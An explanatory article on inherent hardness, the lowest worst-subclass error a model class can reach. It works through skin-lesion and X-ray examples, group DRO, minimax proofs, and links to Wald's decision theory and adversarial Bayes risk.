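# Inherent hardness: the lowest worst-subclass error a model class can reach

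## Subclasses, worst-subclass error and the two causes of a weak subclass

In machine learning, the inherent hardness of a classification task is the lowest error that any available classifier can reach on the kind of case it handles worst. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) defined the term and gave "Bayes robust risk" as another name for it. The idea is used to study classifiers that do well on average but badly on a particular kind of case. Better training can sometimes fix this weakness, but not when every available classifier does at least as badly on its own worst kind of case. Photographs of skin lesions can illustrate most of the terms needed to tell these two situations apart.

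### Superclasses, subclasses and two kinds of error

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph of a mole, and returns a label, such as benign or malignant. The labels it has to predict are the superclasses. A subclass is a finer category that lies wholly inside one superclass, so knowing the subclass is enough to know the correct label. For example, in the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), nearly half of the benign photographs show a colored calibration patch beside the lesion, and none of the malignant photographs do. "Benign with a patch" and "benign without a patch" are therefore subclasses of the benign superclass. A part of the population that can include more than one label, such as photographs of women, is a group rather than a subclass.

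Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, trained a standard image classifier on 80% of 21,804 ISIC photographs and tested it on the rest. Its error rates varied enormously:

| Subclass | Share of the photographs | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with patch | 41% | 0.1% |
| Benign, without patch | 47% | 46.3% |
| Malignant | 11% | 9.8% |

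The average error is the share of all cases that the classifier gets wrong, here about 23%. The worst-subclass error is the highest error rate on any one subclass, here 46.3%. If $\pi_c$ is the share of subclass $c$ in the population and $e_c(f)$ is the error rate of classifier $f$ on it, then

$$\text{average error} = \sum_c \pi_c\, e_c(f), \qquad \text{worst-subclass error} = \max_c\, e_c(f).$$

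A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so the worst-subclass error is always at least as high as the average error.

The 46.3% depends on the classifier's cutoff and on which subclasses are counted. Nauta and colleagues counted a lesion as malignant if the classifier gave malignancy a probability of at least 0.4, a cutoff they chose to catch more cancers. A higher cutoff would lower the error on benign lesions without a patch and raise it on malignant ones. Malignant lesions with a patch do not occur in the archive, so they have no row in the table, but a clinic could easily photograph one. When Nauta and colleagues pasted patches into malignant test photographs, the share that the classifier recognized as malignant fell from 0.886 to 0.191.

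### What a classifier could achieve, and how training picks one

The model class, $F$, is the set of classifiers that training may return. In the skin-lesion experiment, training adjusted only the network's final layers and left the feature-extracting layers fixed, so $F$ was the set of classifiers that the final layers could express on those fixed features. The inherent hardness, or floor, $H(F)$, is the lowest worst-subclass error of any classifier in $F$.

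An older and better-known limit concerns the average. The Bayes error is the lowest average error that any classifier whatever can reach on a given distribution and given inputs. Suppose that 30% of the lesions with a certain exact appearance are malignant. The best single answer for that appearance is "benign", and it is wrong 30% of the time, however clever the classifier. Adding up such unavoidable mistakes over all appearances gives the Bayes error. For classes with shares $\pi_i$ and densities $p_i(x)$, *BOLT* (2025) gives it as

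$$\varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} = 1 - \int \max_i \{\pi_i\, p_i(x)\}\, dx.$$

The limit comes from the overlap between the class densities. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) treats this overlap as a property of the dataset, separate from any fault in the classifier's design. But the Bayes error is an average. Always answering "benign" gives the lowest average error for lesions with this appearance, yet it misses every malignant one. If those malignant lesions formed their own subclass, the error on it would be 100%.

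Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), also aims at an average. It looks for the classifier in $F$ with the lowest average loss on the training data, where the loss is a smooth penalty used in place of a count of mistakes. Every skin photograph has the same weight, so a subclass affects the average in proportion to its size. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) instead computes the average loss for each known group or subclass and tries to minimize the largest of these averages. In the skin-lesion case, it would compare three averages, one per row of the table, and try to reduce whichever was highest at the time. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) describes the method for neural networks. It requires a group label for each training example, but not for new cases at test time.

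Guarding against every possible shift in the data achieves little in classification, as Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) showed in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* They let an adversary reweight individual examples, within a budget, to make the classifier look as bad as possible. When they counted mistakes, a classifier with a lower average error also had a lower worst-case error, as long as the worst case stayed below 100%, and minimizing the worst case led back to the ordinary classifier. Group DRO avoids this because its adversary can only reweight whole groups, which here are the subclasses.

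### Hidden stratification

People who collect data usually record only the superclass. The resulting dataset contains subsets that nobody has recognized, and a model may do badly on one of them while its overall score looks fine. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A held-out test set does not reveal it, because the test labels are just as coarse.

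Their hip-fracture example shows how little a weak subclass can move the total. A model found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 that a radiologist classed as subtle. Those 38 made up 6% of the fractures and about a third of the misses, roughly four out of twelve. (Four is a small number, although the authors report the difference as statistically significant.)

The case of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, is more worrying. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without. A chest drain treats the condition, so the model did worst on untreated patients, the ones for whom a missed diagnosis is dangerous.

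Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found these gaps by having a radiologist add finer labels or look through the model's mistakes for a pattern. They also tried automatic clustering, which picked out the chest drains but helped little on a set of bone X-rays. Such methods should have some success because a performance gap concentrates mistakes in the weaker subclass. If a superclass has two subclasses of equal size, and a classifier gets 90% of one and 60% of the other right, then 80% of its mistakes in that superclass come from the weaker subclass.

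More detailed records help less than one might hope. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the failures that matter clinically do not always line up with the information developers have. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) studied a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, using a dataset with more than 80 annotated factors. Accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined from the annotations, and from 0.61 to 0.92 across 15 groups found by an algorithm. These groups are not subclasses, because each contains both healthy and enlarged hearts. The share of enlarged hearts varied from 8% to 61%, which by itself shifts accuracy. The algorithm also used the model's own predictions to form its groups, which probably widened the spread. Still, the usual categories left a good part of the variation unexplained,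 and the annotations did not fully explain several of the groups.

### Two causes of a weak subclass

Sohoni and colleagues identify two main causes of a weak subclass, dataset imbalance and inherent hardness. Under imbalance, a rare subclass contributes little to the average loss, so ERM may return a classifier that fails on it even though $F$ contains a better one. Group DRO can repair this if the training data carry subclass labels. Under inherent hardness, some members of one superclass look too much like members of another for any classifier in $F$ to do well on every subclass. A different training method or more data of the same kind doesn't help, because only a richer model class or more informative inputs can reduce the lowest worst-subclass error that can be reached.

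*Addressing Hidden Stratification* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) illustrates both causes with a classifier that sorts cats from dogs. It may fail on a breed of cat because the training set has few pictures of that breed, or because the breed looks like a dog. An error table doesn't distinguish the two causes, but giving the breed more weight in training will help in the first case and may do nothing in the second.

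A subclass's size alone is a poor guide to why a model does badly on it. In the bone X-rays that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined, the model's AUC was 0.98 on images showing metal hardware, which made up 11% of the abnormal cases, but 0.76 on degenerative joint disease, which made up 43%. The two causes also don't explain every weak subclass. The original labels had marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal, and a model that trains on wrong labels can do badly on a subclass that is neither rare nor inherently hard.

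Rarity cannot explain the skin-lesion gap either, since benign lesions without a patch are the largest of the three subclasses. Part of the gap comes from the patch itself, which reveals the label. But when Nauta and colleagues painted the patches out, the classifier still got 78.8% of those lesions right, against 53.7% of the lesions that never had a patch. The lesions photographed with patches were apparently easier to classify even without them. Sohoni and colleagues suspect inherent hardness in this dataset, because even group DRO with the true patch labels did not significantly improve results on the lesions without a patch. Their result is suggestive, but the failure of one training method does not prove that every classifier in $F$ would fail.

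### A weak subclass that training can repair

For imbalance there is a clean demonstration, Example 3.1 in the paper by Sohoni and colleagues. Each case consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. There are two superclasses, $-1$ and $+1$, and each has a common subclass and a rare one:

| Superclass | Subclass | Share of its superclass | Mean $(x_1, x_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | common | $1-\alpha$ | $(-4, -4)$ |
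| $-1$ | rare | $\alpha$ | $(4, -2)$ |
| $+1$ | common | $1-\alpha$ | $(4, 4)$ |
| $+1$ | rare | $\alpha$ | $(-4, 2)$ |

Each subclass is a Gaussian with standard deviation $\alpha$ in every direction, so all the subclasses become more tightly clustered as the rare ones become rarer. The model class consists of straight-line boundaries. Training uses the logistic loss, which keeps shrinking as a case moves farther onto the correct side of the line, and caps the size of the model's weights.

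When $\alpha$ is small, the common clouds contribute almost all of the average loss. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, the ERM boundary tends to the diagonal $x_1 + x_2 = 0$, which is the line through the origin farthest from both of their means. The rare subclass of $+1$ is centered on $(-4, 2)$, whose coordinates add up to $-2$, so its center is on the wrong side of this line, about 1.4 units away. If the cloud is tight, nearly all of its members are on the wrong side too. The accuracy of ERM on its worst subclass is therefore at most of order $\alpha$ and falls to zero, while its average accuracy approaches 100%.

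Group DRO has to keep the loss low on all four clouds, and its boundary is the line $x_2 = x_1/4$. All four means lie on the correct side, each at a distance of $12/\sqrt{17}$, or about 2.9, which is 29 standard deviations at $\alpha = 0.1$. The worst-subclass accuracy stays within order $\alpha$ of 1. This line belongs to the model class and makes almost no mistakes on any subclass, so $H(F)$ is close to zero and practically all of ERM's error here is repairable.

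The group DRO line has a lower average error than the ERM line, nearly zero against roughly $\alpha$, so the example does not show a trade-off between the average and the worst case. ERM does not find this line because it minimizes the logistic loss rather than the number of mistakes, and when the weights are capped, moving the boundary farther from the common clouds still lowers their loss. How rare a subclass must be before its error rises depends on the cap. If the weight vector can have length at most 1, the ERM boundary runs through the centers of the rare clouds, and so misclassifies half of their members, when $\alpha$ is about 0.4%. With a cap of one half, this happens at about 5%. With no cap, the weights could grow until the average loss was almost zero, but only if the line put all four clouds on their correct sides. Imbalance can therefore cause high error on a subclass that is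 not inherently hard, but it does not always do so.

Group DRO is harder to use with large neural networks, which can fit every training example. The training loss is then close to zero on every group, so group DRO has almost nothing left to correct, and the errors appear only on new data. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO needed much stronger regularization than usual, meaning a heavier penalty on large weights or an earlier stop to training, to give its full benefit. As the earlier example suggests, the same heavy penalty made ERM worse on its weakest group, where accuracy on a set of bird photographs dropped from 60.0% to 21.3%.

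All of this assumes that the subclasses are labeled, but more often they are not. For unlabeled subclasses, Sohoni and colleagues propose a method called GEORGE. It first trains an ordinary ERM model and clusters the examples of each superclass by the features the model computes for them. It then trains a new model with group DRO, using the clusters in place of the missing subclass labels.

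## The definition of the floor and why every trained model obeys it

Group DRO and GEORGE both search a model class for a classifier with a low worst-subclass error. The limit on both is the inherent hardness, which for a model class $F$ and subclasses $c = 1, \dots, C$ is

$$H(F) = \min_{f \in F}\ \max_{c}\ P(f(x) \text{ is wrong} \mid c).$$

An infinite class may contain no best classifier, only a sequence of ever better ones. $H(F)$ is then the value their worst-subclass errors approach.

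Sohoni and colleagues describe inherent hardness as the "minimum attainable robust error", which agrees with this formula. The formula they display does not quite match their description:

$$\operatorname*{argmax}_{f \in F}\ \min_{c}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \mid z=c}\left[\mathbf{1}(f(x)=y)\right].$$

Here $z$ is the subclass, and the term in brackets is 1 when the classifier is right, so the expression is about accuracy rather than error. "Argmax" also picks out the best classifier instead of its score. Writing "max" for "argmax" gives the best achievable worst-subclass accuracy, and subtracting that from 1 gives the intended quantity:

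$$H(F) = 1 - \max_{f \in F}\ \min_{c}\ P(f(x) = y \mid c).$$

The slip does no harm to their argument, which treats inherent hardness as a lower bound on error throughout.

The order of the minimum and the maximum matters. A classifier that always returns one subclass's label makes no errors on that subclass, so any subclass is easy on its own. The floor is above zero only when no single classifier can get all the subclasses right. A subclass is therefore hard only relative to subclasses with a different label.

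The population shares $\pi_c$ do not appear in the definition, so a subclass that makes up 1% of the population counts as much as one that makes up 60%. This is the main difference from the Bayes error, in which each mistake counts in proportion to how common it is. The floor can be far higher than the Bayes error but never lower, since a classifier's worst-subclass error is at least its average error, which is at least the Bayes error.

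If $F$ contains every possible classifier on the given inputs, its floor is called the unrestricted floor, $H^*$. Adding classifiers to a class cannot raise the minimum, so $H^* \le H(F)$ for every $F$.

### Why the definition allows random answers

Sohoni and colleagues allow a classifier to be random, returning each label with a fixed probability for a given input. Its accuracy on that input is the probability that it returns the correct label.

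Randomness can lower the worst-subclass error, although it cannot lower the best possible average error. For each input, some single label gives an average error at least as low as any mixture of labels. In the earlier example, 30% of the lesions with one exact appearance are malignant. If the benign and malignant lesions are two subclasses, giving them all the same label misclassifies every lesion in one subclass, whereas a coin toss misclassifies half of each on average. A definition of $H^*$ without random classifiers would therefore give a limit of 100% here, even though a coin toss achieves 50%.

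When no single input has positive probability, as with continuous measurements, a classifier doesn't need to flip coins. It can get the same error rates by giving one label to some inputs and the other label to very similar ones. This is a theorem of Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz, which *On the Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem on nonrandomized statistical decisions* (2006) extends to arbitrary measurable loss functions. But the theorem only guarantees that such a rule exists among all decision rules. A restricted class, such as classifiers with straight-line boundaries, may not contain it.

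### A floor of 25%

Sohoni and colleagues illustrate inherent hardness with a drawing of a red and a blue superclass that overlap, where one of the two blue subclasses lies well away from the overlap. The same situation is easy to work out with numbers. Let each case be a single number $x$, and let the three subclasses be

- Red, uniform on $[0, 2]$
- Blue-near, uniform on $[1, 3]$
- Blue-far, uniform on $[4, 6]$.

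The classifier has to answer "red" or "blue". Red and Blue-near overlap on $[1, 2]$, where each has density $\tfrac12$, so half of each subclass lies there. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that a classifier answers "red" at $x$. Counting only the mistakes in the overlap,

$$e_{\text{Red}} \ge \int_1^2 \tfrac12\,(1 - q(x))\,dx, \qquad e_{\text{Blue-near}} \ge \int_1^2 \tfrac12\, q(x)\,dx.$$

The two integrals add up to $\tfrac12$ for every $q$, so the two error rates add up to at least 50%, and at least one of them is 25% or more. This therefore holds for every classifier, random or not.

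It remains to show that some classifier reaches 25%. Consider classifiers that answer "red" below a cut and "blue" above it:

| Cut | Red | Blue-near | Blue-far | Worst-subclass error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 1.25 | 37.5% | 12.5% | 0% | 37.5% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The cut at 1.5 reaches the bound, so $H^*$ is 25%, and so is $H(F)$ for every model class that contains this cut. Tossing a coin for every $x$ between 1 and 2 also gives 25% error on both Red and Blue-near.

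Blue-far has no errors in any row. As Sohoni and colleagues point out, an inherently hard task can still have subclasses on which perfect accuracy is possible, so gaps between subclasses remain. Here, giving all three subclasses the same error rate would require deliberately getting some Blue-far cases wrong.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* does a similar calculation for a restricted model class, that of linear classifiers. In this 2026 paper, each case has two features with normally distributed noise, and the population has two subgroups. One feature, of strength $\mu_c$, points toward the correct label in both subgroups. The other, of strength $\mu_s$, is spurious: it points toward the correct label in one subgroup and away from it in the other. Suppose that a classifier gives weight $w_1$ to the spurious feature and $w_2$ to the reliable one. Rescaling both weights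 does not change its answers, so let $w_1^2 + w_2^2 = 1$. Its error on the worse-off subgroup is then

$$\Phi\big(|w_1|\,\mu_s - w_2\,\mu_c\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Any weight on the spurious feature, positive or negative, hurts one of the subgroups. The value in brackets is never less than $-\mu_c$, and it equals $-\mu_c$ only when $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 1$. The floor is therefore $\Phi(-\mu_c)$, and a single linear classifier can reach it only by ignoring the spurious feature entirely. With $\mu_c = 1$ the floor is about 15.9%.

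### The proof

Let $\hat f$ be the classifier that training returns. Because $\hat f$ is a member of $F$,

$$\max_c P(\hat f(x) \text{ is wrong} \mid c)\ \ge\ \min_{f \in F}\max_c P(f(x) \text{ is wrong} \mid c) = H(F).$$

The proof is simply that no model in a class can have a worst-subclass error below the minimum for that class. It does not depend on how $\hat f$ was found, so the bound applies to models trained with ERM, group DRO, or any method not yet invented, and even to a model whose weights are set by hand by someone who knows the true distribution. Sohoni and colleagues write that the bound holds for a model "regardless of how it is trained or how much data is available". They therefore put inherent hardness outside the scope of GEORGE, which changes only the training.

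The inequality also means that the floor is no higher than the worst-subclass error of any classifier in $F$. The skin-lesion network from the previous section misclassified 46.3% of benign lesions without a patch, so the floor for its model class and those three subclasses is at most about 46%. The network's error rates alone are not enough to determine how far below that the floor lies.

A low floor also doesn't mean that training will reach it. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) separates limits set by the task from limits set by finite data, though it studies the disparity in cost between subgroups rather than the worst error. One theorem covers tasks in which even the best rule has some irreducible cost, which forces a trade-off between overall cost and fairness. Another covers noise-free tasks in which a perfectly accurate and fair rule exists. Even there, any learning procedure that sees only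 finite data will perform unequally in expectation on some task, because several rules can fit the same sample equally well but differ on a subgroup. The first limit resembles the floor, while the second comes from failing to find a good classifier that exists, and more data can help with it.

### Results that can fall below the floor

The proof assumes only that $\hat f$ is one classifier, that it belongs to $F$, and that its error rates are the true ones for the task that defined the floor. A reported worst-subclass error can be lower than $H(F)$ if any of these assumptions fails.

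Researchers often train a model several times from different random starting points and report the average error on each subclass. Each model's worst-subclass error is at least the floor, $H(F)$, but the highest of these averages can be below it, because different runs may fail on different subclasses. Suppose that the task has three subclasses and $F$ contains three classifiers, each of which gets a different subclass entirely wrong and the other two entirely right. Every classifier then has a worst-subclass error of 100%, so $H(F)$ is 100%. Yet if training returns each classifier equally often, the average error on every subclass is 33%.

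The right limit for such averages is the floor of the mixtures of $F$, which are classifiers that pick a member of $F$ at random and use its answer. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) target this floor in *Minimax Group Fairness*, but for groups rather than subclasses. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each group. In each round it finds the model with the lowest weighted error, then raises the groups' weights, with larger increases for groups on which that model had higher error. The final classifier picks at random among the models from all the rounds. With $K$ groups, it comes within $\epsilon$ of the mixture floor on the training data after $\ln K / (2\epsilon^2)$ rounds, or about 5,500 rounds for three groups and a margin of one percentage point. The guarantee assumes that each round finds the best weighted model exactly. No efficient algorithm is known to do this for classification error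 in general, so in practice they had to use heuristics.

**Models outside the class.** Some ensembles take a majority vote instead of picking a classifier at random, and a vote can do better than any mixture. In the example with three classifiers, two of the three are right on each case, so their vote makes no mistakes. The vote is a new classifier that belongs neither to $F$ nor to its mixtures, and only $H^*$ limits it. The same is true of any learner that returns a classifier outside the class it started from. In the skin-lesion experiment, also retraining the feature-extracting layers would have enlarged the class and possibly lowered its floor.

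A claimed floor should specify its model class. Even if no linear classifier on these features can get its worst-subclass error below 30%, a different architecture might. Only a floor that holds for all classifiers rules that out.

**Luck on a small test set.** The floor applies to error rates in the whole population, which a test set only estimates. In the red and blue example, the cut at 1.5 has a true worst-subclass error of 25%. With ten test cases from each subclass, there is about a 28% chance that the measured worst-subclass error is 20% or less. With a hundred from each, the chance is about 2%. A published score slightly below a known floor therefore doesn't contradict it if one of the subclasses is small. Diana and colleagues show that, for a model class of limited complexity, the gap between measured and true worst-group error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square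 root of the number of cases in the smallest group, so a large test set does not help much if that group has only a few dozen cases.

**A different task.** The inputs, the labels and the list of subclasses are all part of the task, and changing any of them can move the floor. In the red and blue example:

| Change to the task | Unrestricted floor $H^*$ |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Add a measurement that separates red from blue in the overlap | 0% |
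| Move Blue-near into the red superclass | 0% |
| Merge Blue-near and Blue-far, in equal shares, into one subclass | 16.7% |
| Split Blue-near at $x = 2$ into two subclasses | 33.3% |

Only the extra measurement makes the original problem easier. Moving Blue-near creates a different problem, and the last two rows change only how the cases are grouped into subclasses. After the merger, the errors on Blue-near are averaged with the Blue-far cases, which have no errors, so the best cut moves up to $x = 5/3$ and the floor drops, even though red and blue are no easier to tell apart. Splitting a subclass can only raise the floor or leave it unchanged, because the error rate of a subclass is a weighted average of the error rates of its parts. The 25% floor therefore depends on how the subclasses are defined as well as on the data.

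Extra inputs can also lower the floor substantially in the linear example. If the classifier received each case's subgroup as an input, it could use the spurious feature with the correct sign in each subgroup, and the floor would drop from $\Phi(-\mu_c)$ to $\Phi(-\sqrt{\mu_c^2 + \mu_s^2})$. For $\mu_c = 1$ and $\mu_s = 2$, it would drop from 15.9% to 1.3%.

### Wald and the minimax rule

The idea of choosing a rule by its worst case is much older than machine learning. According to the entry *Abraham Wald* (2008) in the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences, the statistician Abraham Wald introduced the idea of minimizing the maximum risk in 1939, as part of a general theory that covered both estimation and hypothesis testing. He returned to the idea in *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk* (1945). Scholars have disagreed about how much he owed to John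 von Neumann's 1928 paper on games.

In Wald's setting, a statistician sees some data and must make a decision without knowing which of several probability distributions the data came from. The risk of a decision rule under a given distribution is its expected loss there, and a minimax rule is one whose highest risk is as low as possible. Inherent hardness is a special case in which the subclasses are the unknown distributions, the classifier is the decision rule, and the loss is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. Wald's earlier theory required the loss to vary continuously, which this loss often does not. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1949) dropped that requirement and proved that minimax solutions exist under rather weak conditions. His proof used two-person zero-sum games, in which one player picks the distribution and the other picks the rule.

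The least favorable prior, another concept from the 1939 paper, helps explain the name "Bayes robust risk". A Bayes error is an average over a known population, whereas the floor ignores population shares. Suppose an opponent chooses the shares that make the Bayes error as high as possible. These shares are the least favorable prior. In the red and blue example, the opponent would choose half Red, half Blue-near and no Blue-far. Half of all cases would then lie in the overlap, where every classifier is wrong half of the time, so the Bayes error would be 25%, the same as the floor. With a finite number of subclasses and a class that contains all classifiers, including random ones, the floor $H^*$ always equals the Bayes error of the least favorable population. With a restricted class that lacks mixtures, the floor can be higher than the largest error the opponent can force by choosing the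 shares.

Diana and colleagues credit Martinez and colleagues with proposing the same criterion for classification in machine learning, under the name minimax group fairness. The groups in that work are usually defined by attributes such as race or gender and can contain examples of every label.

### The other meaning of "robust"

Research on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier, uses very similar words for a different quantity. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2021) defines the "adversarial Bayes risk" as the lowest risk any classifier can reach when an adversary may move each input anywhere within a small ball around it. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) counts an error whenever a point can be perturbed into the opposite class. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) uses the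 phrase "Bayes error for deterministic robustness", which is even easier to confuse with "Bayes robust risk". That error comes from overlap between the classes and from the requirement that a prediction agree with the predictions for neighboring inputs.

These quantities are averages over the population and involve no subclasses. With no perturbation, they reduce to the ordinary Bayes error. They can be positive even when inherent hardness is zero. Suppose red cases are uniform on $[0, 1]$, blue cases are uniform on $[1.1, 2.1]$, and the two are equally common. A cut at 1.05 makes no mistakes, so the floor is zero. If an adversary may move each case by up to 0.1, the same cut fails on the 5% of each color nearest to it.

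No other classifier has a lower average error against this adversary. Each red case above 0.9 has a blue partner exactly 0.2 higher, and the adversary can move both to their midpoint, where any classifier gets at least one of the two wrong. These pairs cover 10% of each color, so the average error is at least 5%. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) generalizes this pairing by showing that the largest share of the two classes that can be matched in such pairs determines the lowest possible adversarial error. For a restricted model class, this result is only a lower bound, just as $H^*$ is for $H(F)$.

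## How overlap between classes sets the floor

The unrestricted floor, $H^*$, depends only on the subclasses, especially on how much those with different labels overlap. It is not obvious how high the floor is for a given amount of overlap, because different classifiers put the unavoidable mistakes on different subclasses.

### The floor as the largest Bayes error

Let $p_c(x)$ be the density of subclass $c$, and give each subclass a weight $w_c \ge 0$, with all the weights adding up to 1. The weights act as population shares, but they need not match any real population. With two superclasses, 0 and 1, the weighted densities are

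$$g_0(x) = \sum_{c \text{ in } 0} w_c\, p_c(x), \qquad g_1(x) = \sum_{c \text{ in } 1} w_c\, p_c(x).$$

Answering "0" at $x$ adds $g_1(x)$ to the average error, and answering "1" adds $g_0(x)$. The best classifier for these weights always gives the cheaper answer, so the Bayes error is

$$B(w) = \int \min\{g_0(x),\, g_1(x)\}\, dx.$$

*Lower bounds for hypothesis testing based on information theory* has the same formula for two distributions. With more superclasses, the earlier formula for the Bayes error gives $B(w) = 1 - \int \max_b g_b(x)\, dx$. The unrestricted floor equals the Bayes error under the least favorable prior, so it is the highest value that $B$ can take:

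$$H^* = \max_w B(w).$$

One direction of this equation is easy to show. The floor is never below the Bayes error, whatever the population shares, so every choice of weights gives a valid lower bound, though a poor choice gives a weak one. This also makes the formula useful for estimating the floor from data. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023) remark in *Information Theory* that essentially all the lower bounds in their textbook come from a clever choice of such weights.

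The other half says that some choice of weights gets all the way up to $H^*$. It is a case of the minimax theorem, which gives conditions under which a minimum and a maximum can trade places:

$$\min_f \max_w \sum_c w_c\, e_c(f) = \max_w \min_f \sum_c w_c\, e_c(f).$$

The left side is $H^*$, because for a fixed classifier the maximum puts all the weight on the worst subclass. The right side is the largest Bayes error. Polyanskiy and Wu prove the equality with a geometric argument:

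1. Represent each classifier by a point whose coordinates are its error rates on the $C$ subclasses. Choosing between two classifiers at random gives a point on the line segment between theirs, so the set $S$ of all attainable points is convex. Without random classifiers, this step could fail.
2. Let $T$ be the set of points whose coordinates are all below $H^*$. It is also convex, and it shares no point with $S$, since a classifier in $T$ would beat the floor.
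3. A hyperplane separates two convex sets that share no point. So there are weights, not all zero, for which the weighted sum of the coordinates is at least as high everywhere in $S$ as it is anywhere in $T$.
4. No weight can be negative, because the coordinates of points in $T$ can be as far below zero as one likes, and a negative weight would then make the sum in $T$ arbitrarily large. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
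5. Some points in $T$ come arbitrarily close to $(H^*, \dots, H^*)$, whose weighted sum is $H^*$. Every point in $S$ must therefore have a weighted sum of at least $H^*$, so $B(w) \ge H^*$ for these weights.

The argument needs a finite list of subclasses. Polyanskiy and Wu describe a game in which the equality fails with an infinite list. One player picks a whole number, and the other must name a number at least as large without knowing anything about the first. Any strategy for the second player fails with probability close to 1 against a large enough number, so the worst-case risk is 1. But if the first player draws the number from a known distribution, a high enough answer almost never fails, so the Bayes risk is 0 for every distribution.

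### Least favorable weights and equal errors

Let $w^*$ be the least favorable weights and $f^*$ a classifier that reaches the floor. Then

$$H^* = B(w^*) \le \sum_c w^*_c\, e_c(f^*) \le \max_c e_c(f^*) = H^*.$$

Both ends equal $H^*$, so the average in the middle does too. A weighted average can equal its largest term only if every term with positive weight is that large. So $f^*$ has error $H^*$ on every subclass with positive weight. These are the binding subclasses, which keep the floor from being lower. A subclass with zero weight, such as Blue-far in the earlier example, can have a lower error.

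With only two subclasses, one can draw this as a curve. Suppose that each case is a single reading, normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and that the mean is 0 for red and 2 for blue. If red has weight $w$, the best classifier answers "red" below a cut at $1 + \tfrac12 \ln\frac{w}{1-w}$:

| Weight on red | Best cut | Error on red | Error on blue | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
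| 80% | 1.69 | 4.5% | 37.9% | 11.2% |
| 95% | 2.47 | 0.7% | 68.2% | 4.0% |

The average error of any fixed classifier is a straight line in $w$. The Bayes error is the lowest of these lines at each $w$, so it is a concave curve, and the best classifier's line at each $w$ is tangent to it, as *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) explains. At $w = 80\%$ the tangent slopes because the classifier does worse on blue, so an opponent could raise its average error by moving weight from red to blue. The floor is the height of the curve at its peak, $w = 50\%$, where the tangent is flat and moving weight can't raise the classifier's average error.

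The last row of the table shows how rarity affects a classifier that is optimal on average. If blue makes up 5% of the population, the Bayes error is only 4.0%, but the classifier that reaches it misclassifies more than two-thirds of the blue cases, even with unlimited data and perfect training. The floor on worst-class error is 15.9% in every row.

The least favorable weights also measure how much allowing more error on one subclass can lower the error limit for the others. Polyanskiy and Wu obtain the weights as Lagrange multipliers, which give how much the solution to a problem improves when a constraint is loosened. If $w^*_c$ is two-thirds, then letting the error on subclass $c$ exceed the common limit by a small amount lowers the limit for all the other subclasses by two-thirds of that amount.

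There is seldom a simple formula for these weights. *Bayes estimator for multinomial parameters and Bhattacharyya distances* (2016) has to compute the least favorable prior for an estimation problem numerically. In classification, $B$ is concave, so any local maximum found by such a search is also a global maximum. The algorithm of Diana and colleagues does this kind of search over a restricted model class by repeatedly raising the weights of the groups with the highest errors.

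The least favorable weights do not always determine which classifier to use. If red and blue have equal weighted densities throughout a region, every way of labeling that region gives the same weighted average error, but the worst-subclass error depends on how the mistakes are divided between red and blue. In the earlier red and blue example, every cut between 1 and 2 is optimal for the least favorable weights, but only the cut at 1.5 reaches the floor.

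### When perfect accuracy is possible

Two subclasses overlap if $\int \min\{p_a(x), p_b(x)\}\, dx$ is positive. The unrestricted floor is zero exactly when no subclass overlaps any subclass of another superclass.

To prove this, suppose that subclasses $a$ and $b$ have different labels and that the integral is $s > 0$. If each has weight one half, the Bayes error is $s/2$, so $H^* \ge s/2 > 0$. Now suppose that no such pair overlaps. Then, except on a set of probability zero, every input has positive density only under subclasses of a single superclass. A classifier that returns that superclass's label has zero error on every subclass, so $H^* = 0$.

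Overlap between subclasses with the same label does not raise the floor. Two breeds of cat can look identical without making cats harder to tell from dogs. Checking the subclasses two at a time is enough to determine whether the floor is zero, but the size of a positive floor can depend on all of them together.

### Bounds from the distance between superclasses

The total variation distance between two distributions with densities $p$ and $q$ is

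$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \tfrac12 \int |p(x) - q(x)|\, dx = 1 - \int \min\{p(x), q(x)\}\, dx.$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For two superclasses, let $t$ be the smallest total variation distance between any mixture of the subclasses of one and any mixture of the subclasses of the other. Then

$$\frac{1-t}{2} \;\le\; H^* \;\le\; \min\left\{\tfrac12,\; 1-t\right\}.$$

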